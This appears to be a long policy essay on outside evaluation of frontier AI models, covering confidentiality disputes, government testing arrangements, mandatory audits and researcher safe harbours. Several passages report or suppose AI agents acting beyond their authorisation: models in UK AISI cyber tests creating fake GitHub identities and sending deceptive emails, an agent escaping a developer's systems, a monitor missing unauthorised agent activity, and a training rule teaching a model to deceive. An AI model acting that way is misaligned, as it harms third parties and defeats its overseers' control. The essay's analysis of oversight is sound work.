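Companies can't prevent on-site evaluators from accidentally learning secrets without losing part of the benefit of having them there, because the same casual conversations can give away a research plan or reveal a broken monitor. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo deals with this by restricting what Apollo can publish. According to Apollo's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, the team cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently.

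### Four motives behind one label

When a company withholds something as "intellectual property", it may be protecting its competitive position, preventing misuse, keeping promises to customers, or avoiding embarrassment and liability.

The commercial motive is legitimate. A developer that pays for a discovery and sees a competitor get it free has less reason to pay for the next one, and a developer that lost secrets through an evaluator would probably admit fewer evaluators. Anthropic also presents protecting its secrets as good for the public. It told METR that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If AI is advancing too fast for safety research to keep up, as Anthropic's chief executive has argued, then spreading methods that speed it up does harm. This argument is serious, but it would also justify any redaction that protects Anthropic's lead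 over its competitors, so outsiders can't easily check how much it influences what the company redacts.

Preventing misuse would be a reason for secrecy even if a developer had no competitors. The Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed documentation of safeguards could help people exploit them. The need for secrecy is often temporary, since describing a flaw in a filter does much less harm once the developer has fixed it. But instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous, so a transcript in which a model gives them may have to be kept secret permanently.

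Customers' conversations, code and documents belong to the customers, and a developer often holds them under a promise of confidentiality. The developer can choose to share its own secrets with an evaluator, but it can share customers' material only if its contracts allow it or the customers consent. OpenAI's contracts also treat information about its customers as confidential, but a list of customers is OpenAI's own commercial secret, which it can choose to share.

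Avoiding embarrassment is the hardest motive to detect, since no company will give it as a reason. Charnock and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an evaluator discovers that a monitoring system missed unauthorised activity by an agent, after the developer had assured the public that the system worked. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a possible real case. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible.

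That admission was relevant to the risk and would have taught a competitor very little, so commercial secrecy is a poor explanation for leaving it out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for the difference between the two versions, and it did let METR read the private one.

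### Legal exposure and the cost of going first

A more respectable reason for developers to worry about unwelcome findings is that a court may obtain them. After a data breach at the American bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a forensic report that a security consultant had prepared for it. Charnock and colleagues use the case to show that confidential work by an outside expert can end up in legal proceedings.

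An evaluation could likewise be used against an AI developer in court. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's systems and damages another company, which sues. If an evaluator had warned the developer three months earlier that nobody was reviewing the monitor's alerts, the warning would be strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Refusing to admit evaluators would not remove the legal risk, because a court can also demand the developer's internal emails. But a claimant can use an expert's dated finding far more easily than scattered messages, and without the evaluation, perhaps nobody would have noticed the problem.

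Contracts reduce this exposure only a little. The excerpts OpenAI published allow a party to comply with a court order, but require it to try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment or a protective order (which restricts who may see the material), and let the other party take part in the proceedings. These steps could keep a training method away from competitors during a lawsuit, but they would not stop the claimant from using the evaluator's warning.

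While evaluation is voluntary, only the companies that agree to it take on this extra risk. Suppose two developers have monitors with the same fault, but only one invites evaluators, who publish what they find. Customers, regulators and opponents in court can then cite that developer's documented failure, while the other developer appears to have no fault. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could discourage developers from taking part or lead them to allow less access.

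They reply that a company may gain a reputation for openness, especially if it publishes how it fixed the problem. That depends on customers and investors realising that a competitor that stays silent is probably no safer. The paper also mentions contracts that let a developer withdraw before publication. These would make it less risky to go first, but the public would then mostly see the evaluations that went well. The disadvantage of going first largely disappears if every developer has to accept the same scrutiny, so it gives developers a reason to want a common rule but is a weak reason for any one of them to hide a fault.

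### Which motives apply to an evaluator

Embarrassment and liability do not justify withholding information from an evaluator or findings from the public. An evaluator's job includes finding what the company would rather not hear. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". A company can still fairly ask for a chance to correct factual errors and publish a reply.

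The other three motives can be tested against the case of an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement, works for no competitor and takes no copies away. The duty to customers applies even to this person, because the customers did not agree to let anyone else read their files. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter accepts that exception. However, it can keep evaluators from finding problems with released models that show up only across many users' conversations. Developers could make this less likely by asking customers for permission, removing identifying details, or running the evaluator's software on the conversations and returning only totals.

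An evaluator who has no wish to build a weapon poses little danger of misuse, and often needs to know about weak safeguards in order to test them. Someone else could still break in through the evaluator's access. That risk is a reason to keep the model's weights on the company's own machines, but not to hide what the evaluator could learn from the weights.

Competition gives only a limited reason to keep secrets from this evaluator. It justifies withholding information irrelevant to the question under study, such as pricing plans, and being more cautious with a team that also works for a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum's minimum rule is hard to apply in practice because what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk, as a source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. For example, a scoring rule that made a model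 more capable may also have taught it to deceive. If the company alone decides what is "necessary", it can withhold the scoring rule without anyone outside knowing that it mattered.

Anthropic's conduct supports treating evaluators differently from the public. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at the company to assess how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. They saw the compute data even though Anthropic names compute as one of two things too commercially sensitive to publish. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.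 METR was still free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Withholding evidence from the public also causes problems that giving an evaluator access does not solve. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while people outside have to rely on opaque judgement. Her point is strongest where the science is unsettled, as it is here, because other researchers might interpret the same data differently. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its staff and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together.

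The business, innovation, science and trade committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

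The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne recognised the case for not publishing the material, but argued that the committee could still see it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason does not answer that request, because a committee of Parliament does not develop AI, and sharing the report with it would help other developers only if the material leaked. To refuse again, the company would need to argue that the committee can't keep the material confidential, or that the risk added by each additional reader outweighs the value of that reader's scrutiny.

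## The case for governments as the first testers

Members of Parliament who want to see METR's evidence have to ask Anthropic for it. A government with its own testers can gather evidence directly. Governments also already have rules and buildings for keeping secrets such as weapons designs. Britain and the United States both run institutes that test models before release, and the Trump administration has wanted US agencies to test new American models before their British counterparts do.

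### What state testers can add

A tester needs to know what a dangerous answer looks like, and sometimes only a government has that knowledge. UK AISI bases its tests on risk models, which describe how an AI model's abilities could lead to real harm. It says that detailed risk models often require highly sensitive information about particular routes to harm and the people who might take them. Suppose the published literature on a chemical weapon contains an error and an AI model gives the correct information instead. A private tester relying on that literature would mark the answer wrong, but a government chemist who knows the classified work would recognise it as dangerous.

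Using such knowledge requires secure facilities and staff with security clearance. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and experts from across government contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce. Governments can also give outsiders clearance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using federally funded research centres, which already hold defence contracts and maintain secure facilities, as third-party assessors. The need for clearance therefore favours evaluators whom a government trusts, whether or not they are its employees.

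Government testers do not sell their services to developers, so they lose no revenue when they write a harsh report. They may still have reasons to please the industry. The US commerce secretary has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and CAISI needs the companies' agreement to get access to their models.

Governments can also sometimes order a company to stop if they find a serious danger, while METR can only warn the developer and perhaps the public. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for records of the US review system, and its *Complaint* (2026) describes one such order. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Protect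 Democracy, nobody had used this legal power to control access to an AI model before. However, the power belongs to the bureau, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI can block a release.

All of this supports having a government test a model at some point before release. The reason to have it test *first* is defence. A model that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them or defenders repair them, and defenders gain most while attackers don't yet have the model. Agencies that get it 30 days early can use that time to find and fix weak points in their own systems. A head start helps much less against biological weapons, because no government can protect a whole population against a new pathogen in a month.

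### The American system

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and research. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still unreleased models. NIST did not name the models or give the results.

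President Trump created a second route on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

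The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

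The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. Protect Democracy describes the government's access as exclusive, but the order does not use that word. It also does not define "trusted partner", so it is unclear whether an evaluator such as METR would qualify, or could test the model while the government had it.

The order subjects the government's access to requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property, insider risk and non-disclosure, the kind of terms at issue in *Monsanto*. It also rules out using its section on frontier models to justify mandatory licensing. According to The Next Web, the voluntary 30-day window replaced an earlier plan for a mandatory 90-day review.

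Officials finished the framework by the deadline and went through it with invited companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. People briefed on the meetings described it to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and the models must stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, adds that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

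Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the framework would restrict internal deployment while the government ran its tests. "Employees" could also mean government employees, since the order requires protection against insider risk.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That timing suits an agency preparing for what attackers will soon be able to use, but testing then would not catch a problem like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's internal testing. The framework also leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Agencies can test those without permission, but only after release, so they get no head start.

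CAISI's place in this system is uncertain. The order doesn't name it and only requires the agencies in charge to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Gizmodo, some officials believed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

### UK AISI's tests

UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, but it tests for more than the hacking abilities that the American order singles out. Its priorities in 2024 were chemical, biological and cyber misuse, models' ability to act autonomously, effects on individuals and society such as manipulation, and the strength of safeguards. It concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It tests models before release, and it tests them afterwards to monitor how they perform in use and to build a baseline for judging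 new ones.

UK AISI's tests can go wrong. In July 2026, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Nolan, the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off key cyber safeguards. It is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring. The institute disclosed the incidents even though they embarrassed it and two developers, which supports the case for state testers. But the failure weakens any assumption that a government can test dangerous models safely just because it is used to handling secrets.

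The table compares the three arrangements.

| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | UK AISI's testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Makers of closed models that the NSA's director designates as "covered" | Leading developers that agree to take part |
| What the government gets | Models, often with reduced safeguards or none | Up to 30 days' access, and a say in who gets the model next | Models to test for misuse, autonomy, social effects and weak safeguards |
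| Stage | Before and after release | Before release to trusted partners, preferably in near-final form | Before and after release |
| Basis | Agreements with each company | Voluntary framework | Voluntary access |

### The dispute over who tests first

When access is voluntary, a developer can refuse it, as UK AISI found in September 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. People in Britain feared that Washington would soon be the only place where anyone reviewed frontier AI. Anthropic had said the model, Mythos 5.1, was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad.

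A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make US systems secure before partners received the models. The official also gave another reason, "Because they're American companies", and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

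Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied, though Anthropic declined to comment. It is less clear whether OpenAI held anything back, and the company declined to comment to Bloomberg. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Trump's representatives and the two companies had not immediately responded to requests for comment.

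The US has a sound defensive reason for early access, but British testers need not wait. UK AISI's access would help attackers only if the model or the findings leaked. CAISI and UK AISI can also work at the same time. NIST describes research and evaluations they completed in partnership, after which OpenAI and Anthropic made specific security improvements.

Testing in sequence also takes longer. If US agencies used all 30 days and UK AISI then had the 20-business-day minimum set in the 2026 taxonomy of access, the two rounds would take about 58 days. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a company would be under pressure to shorten the British test or skip it.

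### How a model becomes a national asset

The official's remark about American companies suggests that a model belongs in some sense to the country, though in law it remains the company's property. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the executive order frames AI as a strategic asset as well as a means of attack. The order also makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. On this view, a leak of the weights would harm the country as well as the company, so the government has its own reason to care who can see them.

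The government has also begun to influence who can use the models. According to Protect Democracy, when Anthropic first restored access to Mythos 5 in June, it could offer the model only to organisations that government agencies had designated as trusted partners. The partners' names and the criteria for choosing them are not public. Protect Democracy also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners vetted by the government.

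Export controls can apply to allies as well as adversaries. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A rule like that would cover British testers, however well they keep secrets, and any foreign staff at an American evaluator. In August, it was unclear whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner under the new framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

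This status gives the government a strong interest in helping a developer guard its weights, but it also limits the developer's usual freedom as a trade secret owner to decide who sees them. A confidentiality agreement with UK AISI would protect Anthropic's position under trade secret law, but it would not satisfy officials who wanted US agencies to have the model first.

The government also acquires a stake in the result, though it may not be a commercial one. The NSA defends American systems and spies on foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful for both. An agency that wants to use a model may judge it differently from one that only wants to know whether it is safe to release.

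### A framework that few people can read

Much of the criticism of the US framework is about secrecy. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish it "baffling". Organisations from the left and the right warned in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government. Smaller developers also complain that they cannot prepare to meet criteria they have never seen.

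Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and sued on 1 September. The first release of records, in mid-September, ran to 132 pages. The government had redacted nearly everything except the involvement of two senior officials, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

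Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies joining a related cybersecurity clearinghouse, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October, the government said it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government's index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

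The government cited three of the Act's exemptions for that document: Exemption 1, for classified information; Exemption 3, for information that another statute protects; and Exemption 5, for privileged communications within the government. Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with a White House official's comment in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified, though officials may have classified part of it or classified it later. Exemption 5 is also an awkward fit, because officials had finished the framework and gone through it with companies.

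The government has good reason to keep its benchmarks and thresholds secret, but they are only part of what it is withholding. If they were public, a developer could train its model to score just below the exact threshold for a covered model, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Protect Democracy is asking for the procedure, the participants and the criteria for access instead, and the government could publish most of these without revealing any test questions. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform.

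### Whether testing would follow politics

A government that controls early access can reward its friends. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has made companies compete for favourable treatment and has retaliated against AI companies that refused certain uses of their technology. Protect Democracy opposes the administration in court, but others have similar worries. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the system a "de facto licensing regime". CAISI is also exposed to politics. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was forced out as its director after four days.

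Defenders can point out that CAISI has kept testing models through a change of president, a change of name and an expected shift from safety to speeding up AI development. They can also cite the order's ban on mandatory licensing, though that ban is weaker protection than it looks, because the government instead used export-control powers to restrict Anthropic's models in June. Critics can also cite the request about UK AISI, which the administration reportedly abandoned within three weeks of its becoming public. When officials can change a rule so quickly and in private, developers have little idea what they will be asked to do next.

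A second opinion would help more than assurances of good faith. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. The research centres it proposes would make separate assessments, although federal agencies would still make the final decision. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, wants a civilian agency in charge. Private auditors could provide another check. The administration's AI task force and company leaders have set an end-of-December deadline for hiring them, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

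UK AISI answers to a different government, so it is less likely to share Washington's political biases, which is one of the better reasons to let it test at the same time as US agencies. But it also faces political pressure, because a British government that wants good relations with Washington may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses an American company.

### Findings that stay inside government

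A state tester may learn that a model is dangerous and tell only the developer and other officials. The executive order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to publish anything. After the order, Gizmodo reported that CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models, but that it was unclear whether it could share its findings with the public.

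Confidential findings can still do good, because a developer can fix a flaw without the public hearing of it. But customers can't consider a warning they never see, and outside scientists can't tell which dangers the government has already examined. Protect Democracy argues that people working to prevent another Hugging Face break-in don't know whether the federal review tests for that kind of failure. By contrast, OpenAI and the private evaluators it invited published detailed accounts of the break-in within about six weeks.

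CAISI could publish more without giving away secrets. It has already published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so it evidently considers some of its methods safe to disclose. If it publishes results for foreign models and keeps those for American ones private, readers will reasonably suspect that it is protecting American companies. For each American model, it could at least report which version it tested, for how long and for which dangers, and whether the developer fixed the serious problems CAISI found.

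## The case for access that companies cannot refuse

When Anthropic kept its newest model from UK AISI in September, the institute had no legal right to demand it. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo have no such right either. Some critics conclude that evaluation by invitation is not oversight, however deep the access, because the company picks the evaluator, agrees the scope and decides when the work ends. The two main remedies are for lawmakers to require developers to give outsiders access, and for companies or lawmakers to protect researchers who test released models without permission.

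### What an invitation leaves to the company

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, he cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic can send METR away, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

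A company can benefit from its power to refuse access without ever using it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who fears that the developer will never invite him back unless his report is glowing. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for credible third-party evaluation, cannot remove this pressure. Even an honest evaluator might choose the milder of two defensible wordings, or drop a line of inquiry that would annoy the company. A contract can forbid retaliation, but he would struggle to prove that the company had retaliated by not renewing it. An evaluator who loses access to one frontier developer also has few others to turn to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five in total.

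Companies can also deliver less than they voluntarily promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access on 12 September, but the company signed narrower agreements in November. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented these agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's pledge. In the accord, companies promised only to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Altman's pledge was voluntary, so nobody could force OpenAI to keep it.

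In October, the law and policy site Just Security published *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, in which Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's programme would create meaningful oversight. The site summarised the article as a call for a more "effective, and transparent evaluation system". Anthropic's published criteria require evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It has chosen METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to others, including Hugging Face. These may all be good choices, but Anthropic applies the criteria itself, and outsiders can't tell whom it considered and turned down.

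### What the law requires so far

Europe, Illinois and California each have rules that bear on outside evaluation. Europe's are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's earlier law, SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

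| | EU Code | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same developers as in Illinois |
| From when | New models since August 2025 | January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later | January 2026 |
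| What outsiders do | Test models for systemic risks, with two exceptions | Audit compliance with the Act every year | Nothing that the law requires |
| What they may see | The model, its internal workings "as appropriate", relevant training data and past results | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents | Nothing beyond what the developer offers |
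| How secrets are protected | Security protocols and a duty of confidentiality | Limits on notes and copies, review on the premises, confidentiality terms and redaction | Redaction of published documents |

### Europe's duty to find an evaluator

The Code is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. They can't opt out of the Act itself, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce it by demanding information or access to a model, or by ordering a recall.

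A company that signs the Code must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test the model for the risk in question as part of that assessment. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in that risk and in model testing, adequate security, and an agreement to protect any confidential information they see. The company must give them suitable access, computing power, engineering support and time. The Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most tests. It also protects the evaluators' secrets by barring the company from storing or analysing their inputs or the model's answers without their permission.

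A company can do without external evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer", which broadly means no more dangerous than a model already judged acceptable. It can also do without them if it searches early and fails to find anyone qualified. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds no one must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

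The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a company could abuse it by setting demanding qualifications and then reporting that nobody met them. The European think tank interface also favours outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search for an evaluator fails. But it wants the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to accredit evaluators, which would make it hard for a company to claim that an accredited evaluator was unqualified. Under the current Code, a signatory can still reject a particular evaluator, though it can't easily refuse to be evaluated at all.

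The term "adequate" access is also vague. The Code lists activations, gradients and logits among the things evaluators may need, but only "as appropriate". An evaluator who asks for gradients and gets only chat access would have to persuade the company, or the AI Office, that the test required more. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed Access Levels that would help settle such arguments, because an evaluator could point to a level that fits the model. They suggest Level 1 for minor updates, Level 2 for significant jumps in capability, and Level 3 for step changes or when the decision to release depends on the results.

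### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the only American state that requires an independent audit of frontier developers. The law firm Latham & Watkins found no equivalent in California or New York. The developer hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety.

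The audit covers the developer's compliance with the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must explain how the developer sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses third parties to assess risk, secures unreleased weights, and manages risks from models it uses internally.

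The developer therefore writes much of the standard that the auditor applies. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model can complete nine out of ten steps of a simulated cyberattack, even though six would already be dangerous. If the model completes seven and the company adds nothing, the company has kept its promise and can pass the audit. The auditor can recommend better procedures but cannot set a stricter threshold, and the Act does not require the auditor to test a model. An Illinois audit could therefore reveal that a company had ignored its own rules, but could easily miss a danger that the rules left out.

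The auditor's right to documents is stronger. A developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary and can't withhold a document just because it contains a trade secret. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits reduce the risk of files leaving the building, but they also make an audit harder to check, because an auditor who can't copy a training log may be unable to defend a finding about it six months later.

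Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. It can first redact the report, but only where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing what it removed.

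Even the attorney general gets only the redacted report under these provisions. The Act exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, but it does not require developers to provide one. The Illinois Act would not help a legislature in the position of Liam Byrne's committee, which wants to read METR's full report on Anthropic. It also gives the auditor no way to challenge a redaction.

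The penalties are small. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that skipped its first audit would probably lose more money from the bad publicity than from the fine. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and for the largest developers the share would be far smaller.

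California's SB 53 requires a large developer to report how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it does not require the developer to use any. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) reports that California now wants mandatory audits, as do dozens of countries, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

### AI Assurance Levels

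A law that requires an "audit" does not settle how much the public can conclude from it. To address this, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies and how far its conclusions depend on trusting the company. The Access Levels describe what evaluators receive.

- *AAL-1* is a time-limited audit of a particular AI system. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company. This is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
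- *AAL-2* covers risks across the company. The auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. The paper wants the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.
- *AAL-3* takes still fewer assumptions for granted as the auditor examines the company's systems and procedures. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- *AAL-4* is continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

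A developer might say that it monitors all its internal agents. In an AAL-1 audit of one product, the auditor might never examine that claim. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor could compare the monitoring records with other company data and interview the staff responsible. Neither audit would show that nobody had hidden a group of agents from every record the auditor saw. AAL-4 would have to rule out that kind of deception.

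The proposal also addresses the complaint that companies control evaluations by deciding whom to invite. Brundage and colleagues observe that most contracts are custom-written and rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments. They want standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and they want auditors to choose their own measures and widen the scope when a problem emerges. To protect secrets, only part of the audit team would see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

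Lawmakers could use the levels to specify what kind of audit they require, which Illinois has not done. Its audit must cover the whole company, as at AAL-2, but the auditor doesn't have to examine any AI system closely, which even AAL-1 requires. Readers may therefore take a clean Illinois report as stronger evidence of safety than it is. But companies could not comply with a law that required AAL-3 today, because nobody can yet provide an audit at that level.

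### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can test a released model through an ordinary account, but the testing may break the company's rules. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a cyberattack, someone has to ask it to, and terms of service generally forbid such requests. Because an honest tester and a criminal can type the same words, the company's abuse detection may close both accounts. A ban can end a project halfway through, and the researcher may lose the conversations that supported the findings.

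Researchers also worry about being sued or prosecuted. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, and a company could argue that a researcher who broke its terms had none. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), when it held that people who are allowed to use a system do not break the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and it isn't clear that the policy covers someone who studies, say, whether a model gives racist answers. Copyright law also restricts bypassing technical measures that control access to protected works, and a company might argue that its safety filters are such measures.

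In 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed the policies of seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney. They found that terms written to deter misuse also discouraged honest safety research. Some companies had promised not to sue people who reported security flaws, but the promises did not reliably cover research on harmful outputs. Some also kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. A few ran access programmes for researchers but chose who could join.

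The group proposed that companies offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and disclose dangerous flaws responsibly. Under the technical one, they would promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts for this work. The technical safe harbour is harder to run, because attackers would also claim to be researchers. The group therefore suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, so that approval would not depend on the company whose product they wanted to criticise. It also suggested giving anyone who loses an account a proper appeal.

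American law has changed little since. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for this kind of research, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms. If that is right, changing copyright law would not help much, because a company can close a researcher's account without relying on any statute.

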